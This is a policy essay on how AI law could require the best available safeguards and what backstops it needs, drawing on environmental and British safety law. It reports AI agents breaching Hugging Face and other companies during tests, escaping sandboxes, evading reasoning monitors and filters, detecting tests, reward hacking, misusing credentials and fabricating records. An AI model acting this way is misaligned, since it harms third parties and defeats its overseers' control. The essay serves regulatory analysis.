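Some safeguards have improved a lot. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, for example, cut the success rate of automatically generated attacks about twentyfold in the company's own tests. If potential harm doubled every four months, that growth would cancel the gain in about 17 months. The developer would then need another improvement of the same size, and it could no longer get one by adding classifiers to a system that had none.

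Developers also differ widely in how well their safeguards work. In July 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, tested how much an attacker would have to spend to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attempts, but defeating the safeguards of either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard built entirely from defenses that other developers already use, which is close to a best-available-safeguard duty.

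A duty like that could lower the risk quickly, since attackers can choose the weakest model. Suppose the worst developer's safeguards miss 50 percent of attempts and the best developer's miss 1 percent. If the worst developer matched the best, the residual risk from its model would fall fiftyfold. If that risk then doubled every four months, it would take just under two years to return to its original level. But once every developer has caught up, further reductions have to come from new safeguards.

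A new model can also be harder to guard than the one before it. OpenAI's safety report on its newest models, quoted in thezvi's newsletter commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes "regressions in jailbreak resistance", meaning that users could more easily trick the models into ignoring their rules. OpenAI adjusted how the models refuse high-risk requests. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading a monitor that reads its written reasoning.

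That may be part of a trend. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied two abilities that make this kind of monitoring less useful: solving problems without writing out the reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Better base models and some design changes increased the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase the second. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies but expect models to become harder to monitor in this way as they grow more intelligent.

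AISI has tracked a wider set of properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving AI agent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. Monitors may therefore be missing a growing share of misbehavior, apart from how much harm that misbehavior could do.

Measuring the missed share is also becoming harder. OpenAI has acknowledged that each generation of its models is better at detecting tests, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real use. All six did so less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Many seem to have misjudged the test's purpose. A test can therefore make a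 model look less safe than it is, as well as safer.

Even a good scale for rating jailbreaks, the tricks that get past a model's safeguards, could miss a rising risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has drafted such a scale, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. Under the draft, a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if it gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer. Those models and tools keep improving, so a jailbreak that scores zero in 2028 might allow more damage than one that scores three today. Engineers can use such a scale to decide what to fix first, but an agency couldn't use it to tell whether the public was getting safer.

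Users can remove many of the safeguards on open models, whose weights are published. AISI found that these models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre now puts the gap at 4 to 6 months and expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, Help Net Security reports. If the duty covered only models that run on their developers' own servers, it would delay some kinds of misuse by about half a year.

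### Unused safeguards and missing ones

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the U.S. government's AI testing center who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks the episode unfolded in nearly the same way as an attempted AI takeover would. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, adds that the agents did not try to take over completely or treat humans as obstacles to overcome.

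CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* describes several incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people.

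OpenAI responded by slowing down. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, an agent in training got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI announced a broader pause, according to the Press Trust of India. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

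A best-available-safeguard duty would have helped only where a working safeguard existed and nobody had used it. AISI's incident is the clearest example. AISI had given the agents internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker. After the incident, it paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Restricted internet access and live monitoring are familiar security measures, and AISI needed only about two months to put them in place. AISI doesn't sell AI models, so commercial pressure can't be the only reason people leave safeguards unused.

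Anthropic's misconfigured tests probably belong in the same category. A law could have required someone to check the configuration before each test, although such a rule would not prevent every mistake.

A best-available-safeguard rule could have addressed only part of the problem behind the Hugging Face breach. Engineers know how to isolate a computer from the internet, and a strict duty could have required OpenAI to do it more thoroughly. But nobody knows how to train an agent so that it reliably leaves other people's systems alone. According to Christiano, models trained to get high scores increasingly cheat to get them, and penalizing the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He doesn't think any of the proposed fixes is reliable yet.

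OpenAI probably knew of no safeguard that would have kept GPT-6.1 Astra within its authorized scope. It had a finished product and a strong commercial reason to release it, so it would presumably have used such a safeguard if it had one. A pure best-available-safeguard duty would still have allowed the release, as long as OpenAI used the best methods it had, so the company's decision to withhold the model was stricter than the duty.

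The training pauses are harder to classify. If OpenAI spent the two weeks in August installing controls that other companies already had, a duty to use the best available safeguards could have forced it to install them earlier. The duty would have had no effect if OpenAI had to invent the controls.

A regulator would need to sort many more incidents in this way, and California's current law may not give it the information to do so. According to CalMatters, SB 53 requires developers to report only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe. Governor Newsom has asked state agencies how to extend this requirement to AI agents that escape human control. Reports of near misses would be especially useful for finding unused safeguards, because the developer often learns within weeks what would have prevented the incident.

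### Eighteen doublings between reviews

If AI task lengths kept doubling every four months, they would double 18 times in the six years that EPA may leave between reviews:

| Interval | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Six-year review in water law | 18 | About 262,000 times |
| Three years to comply with a new water limit | 9 | 512 times |
| 18-month wait under the SAFE AI Act | 4.5 | 23 times |
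| One-year review of a California framework | 3 | 8 times |
| One quarter | 0.75 | 1.7 times |

The trend might slow down, so the top row is not a forecast. At AISI's earlier estimate of one doubling every 8 months, six years would bring a 512-fold increase instead. Even so, an agency that reviewed its rules every six years would be regulating models very different from the ones it had studied.

The agency's tests may go out of date faster than its rules. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. The law should therefore fund the agency to keep building new tests and let it retire old ones without a full rulemaking, rather than name a particular test.

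Infrequent reviews add more risk when safeguards improve quickly. If reviews happen every six years, the required safeguards are six years old just before each one. If the share of attempts that the best safeguards miss halves every two years, those old safeguards let through eight times as many attempts as the best new ones. With yearly reviews, they would let through at most 1.4 times as many. Frequent reviews can make people much safer, but they can't reverse the trend in the table of residual risk, because the table already assumes that developers use the best safeguards at every point.

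Yearly reviews would be hard to run through ordinary rulemaking, since EPA took three years to get from its decision to regulate PFOA to a final rule. The statute itself could instead give developers a standing duty to match the best safeguards shown to work. The agency would then only have to verify each new safeguard and announce a deadline, perhaps 90 days. Developers would be less certain about what the law will require next year, but they also don't know what their own models will be able to do by then.

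ARI's blueprint keeps a fixed cycle for setting standards and adds quicker reporting. Developers would tell the government every quarter how much of their AI research they had automated, and report any major change within four business days. ARI focuses on automated research because it could make capabilities advance too fast for any fixed review cycle. The agency could use these reports to tell when its standards were becoming outdated, but it would still need the power to change them before the next scheduled review.

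### If AI speeds up safeguard research too

An optimist might reply that AI will help researchers build safeguards as well as models, and to some extent it already does. OpenAI gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures in its models. According to Infobae, the agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and making up records without telling the user.

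But the reply works only if AI speeds up safeguard research more than capability research. If it doubles the speed of both in the earlier example, potential harm doubles every six months, the missed share halves every year, and the residual risk doubles every year instead of every two. Equal acceleration would help only if safeguards were already improving faster than models were becoming dangerous, because the risk would then fall faster.

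The types of work that AI has sped up most give some reason for doubt. Epoch AI links the fastest progress to tasks whose answers a computer can check, since developers can easily train models on them. Some safeguard research is like this, such as when an auditing agent tries thousands of disguised requests and a program records which ones work. Other questions have no automatic check, such as whether a filter will stop an unfamiliar attacker, or whether a model that behaves well in tests will still do so when it has more power.

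Researchers' impressions of the speed-up are unreliable. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model told METR they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Yet METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. A developer that claims AI has made its safety team ten times as productive should be able to show a corresponding fall in the missed share.

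A law could try to favor safeguards by requiring developers to devote a set share of their AI research computing to them, or to give independent safety researchers early access to the best models. The computing requirement would be easy to audit, but a company could meet it by labeling a lot of ordinary product work as safety research. Early access might do more, because outside researchers could find weaknesses that the agency could then require every developer to fix.

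### Duties that rise with capability

The law could also require more of developers as their models become more dangerous, just as EPA requires more treatment for dirtier source water. A developer with a weak model might need only refusal training, while one with a strong model would need classifiers, account checks and better security for the weights. This is sensible because a safeguard that is too expensive for a model that could do $10 million of harm may be worth the cost for one that could do $10 billion.

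Anthropic already has a policy of this kind. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez describes the policy's threshold as the point at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development.

The same policy shows how hard it can be to tell when a threshold has been crossed. In August Anthropic reported that it didn't believe its models had reached this one. METR's best estimate for October was that the rate of progress had roughly doubled, which is right at the threshold, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as thinking the threshold had already been crossed. If a law used this threshold, a developer in this position could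 argue for months that the stricter duties didn't apply yet. The statute should apply them as soon as a credible estimate includes the threshold, and let the developer try to prove that its models are still below it.

Rising duties would help most with safeguards that exist but that developers don't yet use, and they can't require a safeguard that nobody has invented. RAND's highest level of security for model weights seems out of reach, and no known training method reliably keeps an agent within its authorized scope. A developer whose model is dangerous enough to need both would already be using the best available safeguards, and the agency could reduce the risk further only if it could legally stop the model.

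## What should the law require when the best available safeguards are not enough?

A rule that requires only feasible safeguards can't stop a dangerous model when no better safeguard exists, so the law would also need a backstop. U.S. air pollution law has had one since 1990.

### Technology first, then risk

In 1970 Congress told EPA to limit toxic air pollutants to a level that gives "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". For a carcinogen with no known safe dose, that seemed to mean zero emissions, which would have closed factories. EPA mostly avoided choosing between closing factories and allowing some risk by setting standards for only seven pollutants over the next 20 years.

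One of the seven was vinyl chloride, a gas that factories turn into PVC plastic and that can cause liver cancer. EPA based its 1976 limit on the best available technology. The next year it proposed a stricter limit and a goal of zero emissions, but in 1985 it withdrew the proposal, largely because of the cost. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that EPA had considered cost too early. Judge Robert Bork wrote that EPA must first decide what level of risk is safe, without considering cost or feasibility, and may consider both only when it then decides how much extra protection to add. He also wrote that "safe" needn't mean free of risk, so EPA didn't have to ban the gas.

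EPA applied the ruling to benzene in 1989. It decided that a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 100 in a million would normally be acceptable for the person most exposed to a plant's emissions.

In 1990 Congress changed the order of work. EPA now had to set technology standards for each industry that emitted any of 189 listed pollutants, without first working out how dangerous the emissions were. Within eight years of each standard, it had to review the risk that remained. The result is a scheme with three zones:

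| Lifetime cancer risk to the most exposed person | What EPA does |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | It need not set a further standard to reduce cancer risk |
| From 1 to about 100 in a million | It normally accepts the risk, but considers whether a further cut is worth the cost |
| Above about 100 in a million | It normally has to cut the risk, whatever the cost |

Environmental groups argued that EPA had to reduce the risk to 1 in a million. The same appeals court disagreed in a 2008 case, also called *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*. It held that the figure only triggers EPA's duty to act, and that EPA may respond by keeping the existing standard if that standard already gives an ample margin of safety. EPA could therefore leave its rule for makers of synthetic organic chemicals unchanged, although the highest risk near those plants was about 100 in a million.

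Later evidence undermined that decision. In 2016 EPA concluded that ethylene oxide, which some of the plants emit, causes cancer at much lower doses than it had thought. When it reviewed the industry again, it estimated the highest cancer risk at about 2,000 in a million, and in 2024 it ordered further emission cuts. The Clean Air Act sets a deadline for only one risk review after each technology standard, but it requires technology reviews at least every eight years. An AI law should require both kinds of review repeatedly, because estimates of AI risk are even more likely to be wrong.

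The case of the seven pollutants shows the danger of starting an AI law with a limit on risk. If an agency must decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable before it can require a misuse filter, it may spend years requiring nothing. Under the 1990 design, the agency would require the filter first and could debate acceptable risk later.

But eight years is far too long to wait with AI. The risk review would have to come before release, and again whenever somebody found a way to make the model more capable. An AI agency also couldn't compare a model's risk with a figure like 100 in a million. It would probably have to start the review when a model reached a set capability, and judge the remaining risk with much less information.

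### The British ceiling

British safety law deals with uncertainty partly by making employers prove they have done enough. Employers must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed by a rockfall, the Court of Appeal said an employer may skip a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If prosecuted, an employer must prove that it couldn't reasonably have done more.

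Regulators call the result "as low as reasonably practicable", and Koessler and colleagues list it, alongside best available technology, as one way to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It requires more than reasonable care, under which the developer didn't have to buy the hypothetical monitoring system that cost $30 million a year and prevented $10 million in expected harm. British regulators have treated a cost as grossly disproportionate when it exceeds the benefit by a factor of about 2 to 10, using higher multiples for greater risks. At a multiple of 2, the developer could still refuse to buy the system. At 10, it would have to buy it at any price up to $100 million.

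Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in its policy document *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), treats some risks as unacceptable whatever the benefits of the activity, except in extraordinary circumstances. For members of the public, it suggests a ceiling of a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year. A company above the ceiling has to reduce the risk or stop, regardless of cost.

A pure feasibility rule lacks a ceiling like this. But no developer could prove that its model was below such a ceiling. If the law took the burden of proof literally, it would ban every frontier model, including many that are probably harmless. If it accepted a well-argued safety case instead, the agency would again have to use its judgment.

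I think a ceiling on risk is still worth having, because some cases are clear. OpenAI's own tests showed that GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope. A developer with that result would find it hard to argue that the model was under any sensible ceiling, even if nobody could quantify the risk.

### Can "best available safeguard" mean "do not build"?

An agency without an express ceiling might try to get the same result by calling abstention a safeguard, because not training a model is certainly effective and every developer can afford it. American courts would probably reject this reading.

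The Clean Air Act lets EPA base limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". In 2015 EPA decided that the best system included shifting electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. It expected coal's share of U.S. electricity to fall from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent by 2030. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that EPA couldn't do this. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" to make a decision of such economic and political weight, and that a vague phrase in a seldom-used section wasn't enough. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan argued that Congress deliberately chose the broad word "system" so that EPA could respond to new problems.

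EPA's plan left many coal plants running. An agency that read "best available safeguards" as permission to forbid a model would be claiming more power than EPA did, from equally vague language.

EPA's reluctance to make permit applicants build a different plant raises the same question on a smaller scale. In *Sierra Club v. EPA* (2007), a company wanted to build a power plant in Illinois next to a seam of high-sulfur coal. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, said the best available control was to bring in cleaner coal from elsewhere. The appeals court sided with EPA, which had treated that change as a redesign rather than a pollution control because the company had planned the plant to burn the coal beside it. Judge Richard Posner admitted that it is hard to draw the line between a control and a redesign.

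It would be harder still for AI. If a developer describes its product as an agent that works unsupervised on the open internet for weeks, cutting off its internet access or adding a human supervisor arguably turns it into a different product. A rule that protects the developer's design would therefore protect the features that make it dangerous.

A statute could settle these points in advance. The following wording is invented:

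> *The agency shall forbid the training, internal use or release of a frontier model if the best available safeguards would leave an unacceptable catastrophic risk. It shall do so whatever the cost to the developer. It may instead require the developer to remove or limit a capability. The developer must show that the remaining risk is acceptable.*

The first sentence gives the clear authorization that Roberts found missing. It mentions internal use because a model can do damage before its developer sells it to anyone. The third sentence addresses the redesign problem, and the last puts the burden of proof on the company that holds the evidence. Congress would also have to give some guidance on what "unacceptable" means, for example by setting a ceiling or listing the factors that count. Otherwise a court might object, as Justice Rehnquist did in the Benzene case, that Congress had left the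 basic policy choice to the agency.

### Emergency orders

Most of the powers lawmakers are now considering to halt AI development or deployment are for emergencies. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or deployment if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*.

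Anthropic's October draft is narrower. CNA reports that the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Even after finding such a danger, Commerce would need a judge's order to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it, according to Business Today.

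California's expert panel proposed a faster procedure. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials could order an immediate halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that humans would lose control. The order would stand while a court reviewed it, though the developer could ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked, lift the order when the danger passed, and investigate what went wrong. CalMatters describes the power as intended for cases where a company refuses to contain its own system. Creating the power would require legislation, which Governor-elect Xavier Becerra says he will pursue quickly.

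ARI would also let the government act before going to court. Its proposed order would take effect immediately, cover training and internal use as well as release, and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit. To extend the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under Anthropic's draft, an outside evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to Commerce, and the model could keep running during that time and until a judge ruled.

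ARI's sequence is clearly better for a fast-moving accident, because an AI agent that is breaking into other companies' computers can do a lot of harm while lawyers prepare a petition. A wrongful three-day halt costs the developer money, but courts can correct it quickly.

But these powers don't close the gap that a feasibility rule leaves, because nearly all of them depend on imminent danger. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. That is a large risk, but the chance on any one day is about 1 in 365,000, so an official would struggle to convince a judge that disaster was imminent. The model could stay in use for years without ever meeting the test. California's second trigger, a serious risk of losing control, is broader and might cover some of these cases.

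A bill's definitions can also exclude the incident that prompted it. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to others. The breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released. The July FRONTIER Act seems less likely to exclude such a breach. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists loss of control as a critical safety incident, and seems to exempt designed evaluations only where a model deceives its developer.

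No emergency order can recall published weights that strangers have already downloaded, so for open models the decision has to come before release.

### Permission before release

An emergency power lets a company run its model until the government finds a reason to stop it, while the MONITOR Act's license requirement would make the company wait for approval first.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, falls somewhere between the two. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency (NSA) would have 30 days to review a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could deploy it if the agency missed its deadline.

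| Proposal | What can stop a model | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's October draft | A judge's order, at Commerce's request, over an imminent catastrophe | The model stays in use |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce's finding of an imminent catastrophic risk | The model stays in use |
| California panel | A state order over an imminent catastrophe or serious risk of lost control | The model stays in use |
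| ARI's emergency order | A federal order over present or imminent severe harm | The model stays in use |
| American AI Security Act | NSA recommendations that the developer hasn't carried out | The developer may release it after the deadline |
| MONITOR Act | A refusal of approval | The developer may not release it |

The deadline in the Gottheimer bill protects developers from a slow agency, but it also gives them a reason to submit models that are hard to assess. An understaffed NSA might miss the deadline most often on the most complicated models, which probably need review most. A better rule would let simple cases through automatically and hold any model that crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

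Licensing closes the gap only if the regulator can refuse a license to a developer that has done everything feasible. If the regulator has to approve any model with the best available safeguards, licensing only checks compliance. Congress would have to write the grounds for refusal into the law, much as in the illustrative clause above.

Critics of licensing usually complain that officials get blamed for approving something harmful but rarely for delaying something useful. The worry is fair for AI, which may speed up medical research. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring the regulator to publish its reasons for a refusal and to reconsider when the developer brings new evidence.

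### Limits on growth

Another option is to slow capability growth until safeguards catch up. The SAFE AI draft includes limits on that growth. According to CalMatters, California's panel would allow the state to limit the use of AI to design AI, and would make developers disclose how much computing they use to automate their research. Common Dreams reports that Dario Amodei's November outline includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one.

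Suppose that potential harm doubles with each generation of models, that a generation takes four months, and that the share of dangerous attempts that safeguards miss halves every year. In a year, potential harm grows eightfold and the missed share halves, so the residual risk is four times as high. Now add a 90-day wait, which stretches each generation to about seven months. The residual risk after a year grows by a factor of

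> 2^(12/7 − 1) ≈ 1.6

Growth is much slower, but the risk still rises. To hold it level, each generation would have to take a full year. The real effect of a 90-day wait would probably be smaller, since developers could prepare the next model by other means in the meantime.

A fixed delay is therefore a crude tool. It slows developers with excellent safeguards as much as those with poor ones, and it ends on schedule even if nobody has learned anything. The safety thresholds in Amodei's outline would tie the length of the wait to progress in safety, which is closer to what a backstop should do. But somebody has to measure that progress, and developers will be eager to show that they have met the thresholds.

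Limits on training compute would be easier to enforce than either. But ARI notes that more efficient algorithms may let a model trained with less compute match today's best models, so a compute limit would gradually stop limiting capability.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and make companies suspend work on advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety requirements. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders pushes plan to ward off AI ‘catastrophe for humanity’* notes that regulators would have to define how much improvement across many abilities is too much. The suspension would usefully give the industry a reason to want the rules finished quickly, but it would also let an administration that opposes AI halt the industry by never finishing them.

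### Rules against weakening

ARI would give AI law a rule against weakening protection, much like the one in drinking water law. Regulators could relax a technical requirement if safety research justified it, but they could never expose the public to "lower safety margins" than in the previous cycle. They also couldn't drop any of the five risk areas the statute would cover, such as loss of control.

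ARI sensibly protects the margin rather than any particular safeguard. Suppose the first standards required a person to approve every action an AI agent took, and researchers later built an automated monitor that caught more mistakes. A rule that locked in the original requirement would keep the worse safeguard in place.

The effect of the rule depends on how "safety margin" is defined. If it means how well the safeguards perform, a developer whose filter misses 1 percent of attempts complies as long as that figure stays at 1 percent, even if its models become eight times as dangerous. If it means the gap between what the model could do and what the safeguards can prevent, every increase in capability uses up some of the margin, and the developer has to improve its safeguards or stop. The second definition protects the public better, but it is also much harsher on developers, and a court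 would be unlikely to adopt it unless Congress spelled it out.

Another ARI provision might do as much. It would require each developer to state in its safety framework the conditions under which it will stop, and would halt further development or deployment while anyone disputes whether a safeguard is adequate. It would apply even without an emergency. A statute would need to say who may raise a dispute, since a competitor could otherwise halt a rival's model by disputing its safeguards.

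All of these protections would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed them.

### Stops without published rules

The federal government already blocks AI models without a law of this kind. The News International reported in *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* that Anthropic halted access to two of its models on 12 June because of U.S. export controls and restored it on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the restrictions. ARI wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

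The system is officially voluntary. MeriTalk reports that President Trump, in a June executive order, asked agencies to create a framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before sharing it more widely, and that the order explicitly avoided creating a licensing requirement. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress.

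Holds like these may have prevented harm, but outsiders can't tell. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* criticizes the government for never explaining why it lifted the restrictions on Anthropic or what had made the model safe. It says OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it considers similarly capable, was treated very differently, and it asks whether officials were punishing Anthropic after the company's falling-out with the Pentagon. The lack of public evidence to settle that question is itself a problem.

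Unlike most supporters of regulation, the Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* warns that a broad shutdown power would let a president censor AI companies whose models produce content he dislikes. It calls for a clear threshold for action and a hearing before a judge, and praises Anthropic's draft for its figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

Cato is right to worry about abuse, but the figures only set how severe the harm must be, and "foreseeable" and "imminent" don't specify how likely. An official could still treat a small chance of harm as enough to act against a company they wanted to target, or dismiss a large chance to protect one they favored. Published test results and written reasons would restrain officials better than a threshold number of deaths. Leaving a stopping power out of an AI law also wouldn't leave the president without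 one, since the government used existing export controls in June.

Companies' own promises to stop are also unreliable. Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It rewrote that policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This weakens the commitment when competition is close, which is when developers are most tempted to neglect safety. Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and in November he said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

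A decent argument for the change is that if one careful company stops alone, its less careful competitors take over the market, and the public may be no safer. But this is also the best argument for a legal backstop, since a law can stop all the developers in a country at once.

### If the risk moves abroad

A law can't stop developers in other countries. Amodei gives this as one reason for opposing a full pause, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The objection is stronger for AI than for pollution. If a chemical plant moves overseas, most of its toxic emissions go with it, whereas a catastrophe caused by a foreign AI model could reach everyone.

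Still, a country that stops its own developers removes one source of risk, even if another remains. Suppose the developers in each of two countries have an independent 2 percent chance per year of causing a global catastrophe. The yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is then 3.96 percent. If one country stops and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 2 percent. Stopping would increase the total risk only if it raised the other country's risk above 3.96 percent, nearly double what it was.

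If the leading developer stops, its engineers and investors might move, or the other country might take the lead with weaker safeguards. But developers that copy the leader could also slow down, because they would have less to copy. The calculation also leaves out Amodei's greatest worry, the power an authoritarian government might gain by being first. Someone who thinks this would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe will accept much more risk to prevent it.

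The strength of the objection also depends on how long the stop lasts. It is strong against a permanent ban but weak against a short delay to fix a known fault, because a country that is six months ahead can halt for 90 days and still be ahead.

Racing ahead also protects a country only if its rivals can't steal what it builds. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing model weights from U.S. companies. If so, each new American model may strengthen China too, and a company that stopped to secure its weights would be protecting the country's lead. Wiblin suggests that Congress could require companies to fix such security problems before they train more powerful models. He also thinks tighter controls on chip exports would strengthen the American position in any treaty talks with China, though a stronger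 position doesn't guarantee a treaty.

Some developers may threaten to move abroad. A US law can reduce the incentive by covering every model a company offers in the country, wherever the company trained it, as the EU's rules do. Companies that moved would still need to meet American safeguard requirements to serve American customers, although the law wouldn't prevent a foreign laboratory from causing an accident.

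Congress might still want an exception for a real national security need. The Clean Air Act's exception for toxic pollutants lets the President exempt a plant for up to two years, and renew the exemption, if the necessary technology isn't available and the exemption serves national security. In July 2025 President Trump used this power for dozens of chemical plants covered by the 2024 rule, which EPA had issued after finding a cancer risk of 2,000 in a million. When it issued the rule, EPA had concluded that the plants could comply.

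The same thing could easily happen with AI, where nearly every frontier developer can claim that it is helping the country stay ahead of China. An AI statute could make the exemption harder to abuse by requiring the President to name the foreign competitor, give Congress evidence that a delay would let the competitor catch up, and renew the exemption every 90 days. It could also deny the exemption to any developer that hasn't secured its model weights against that competitor's spies.
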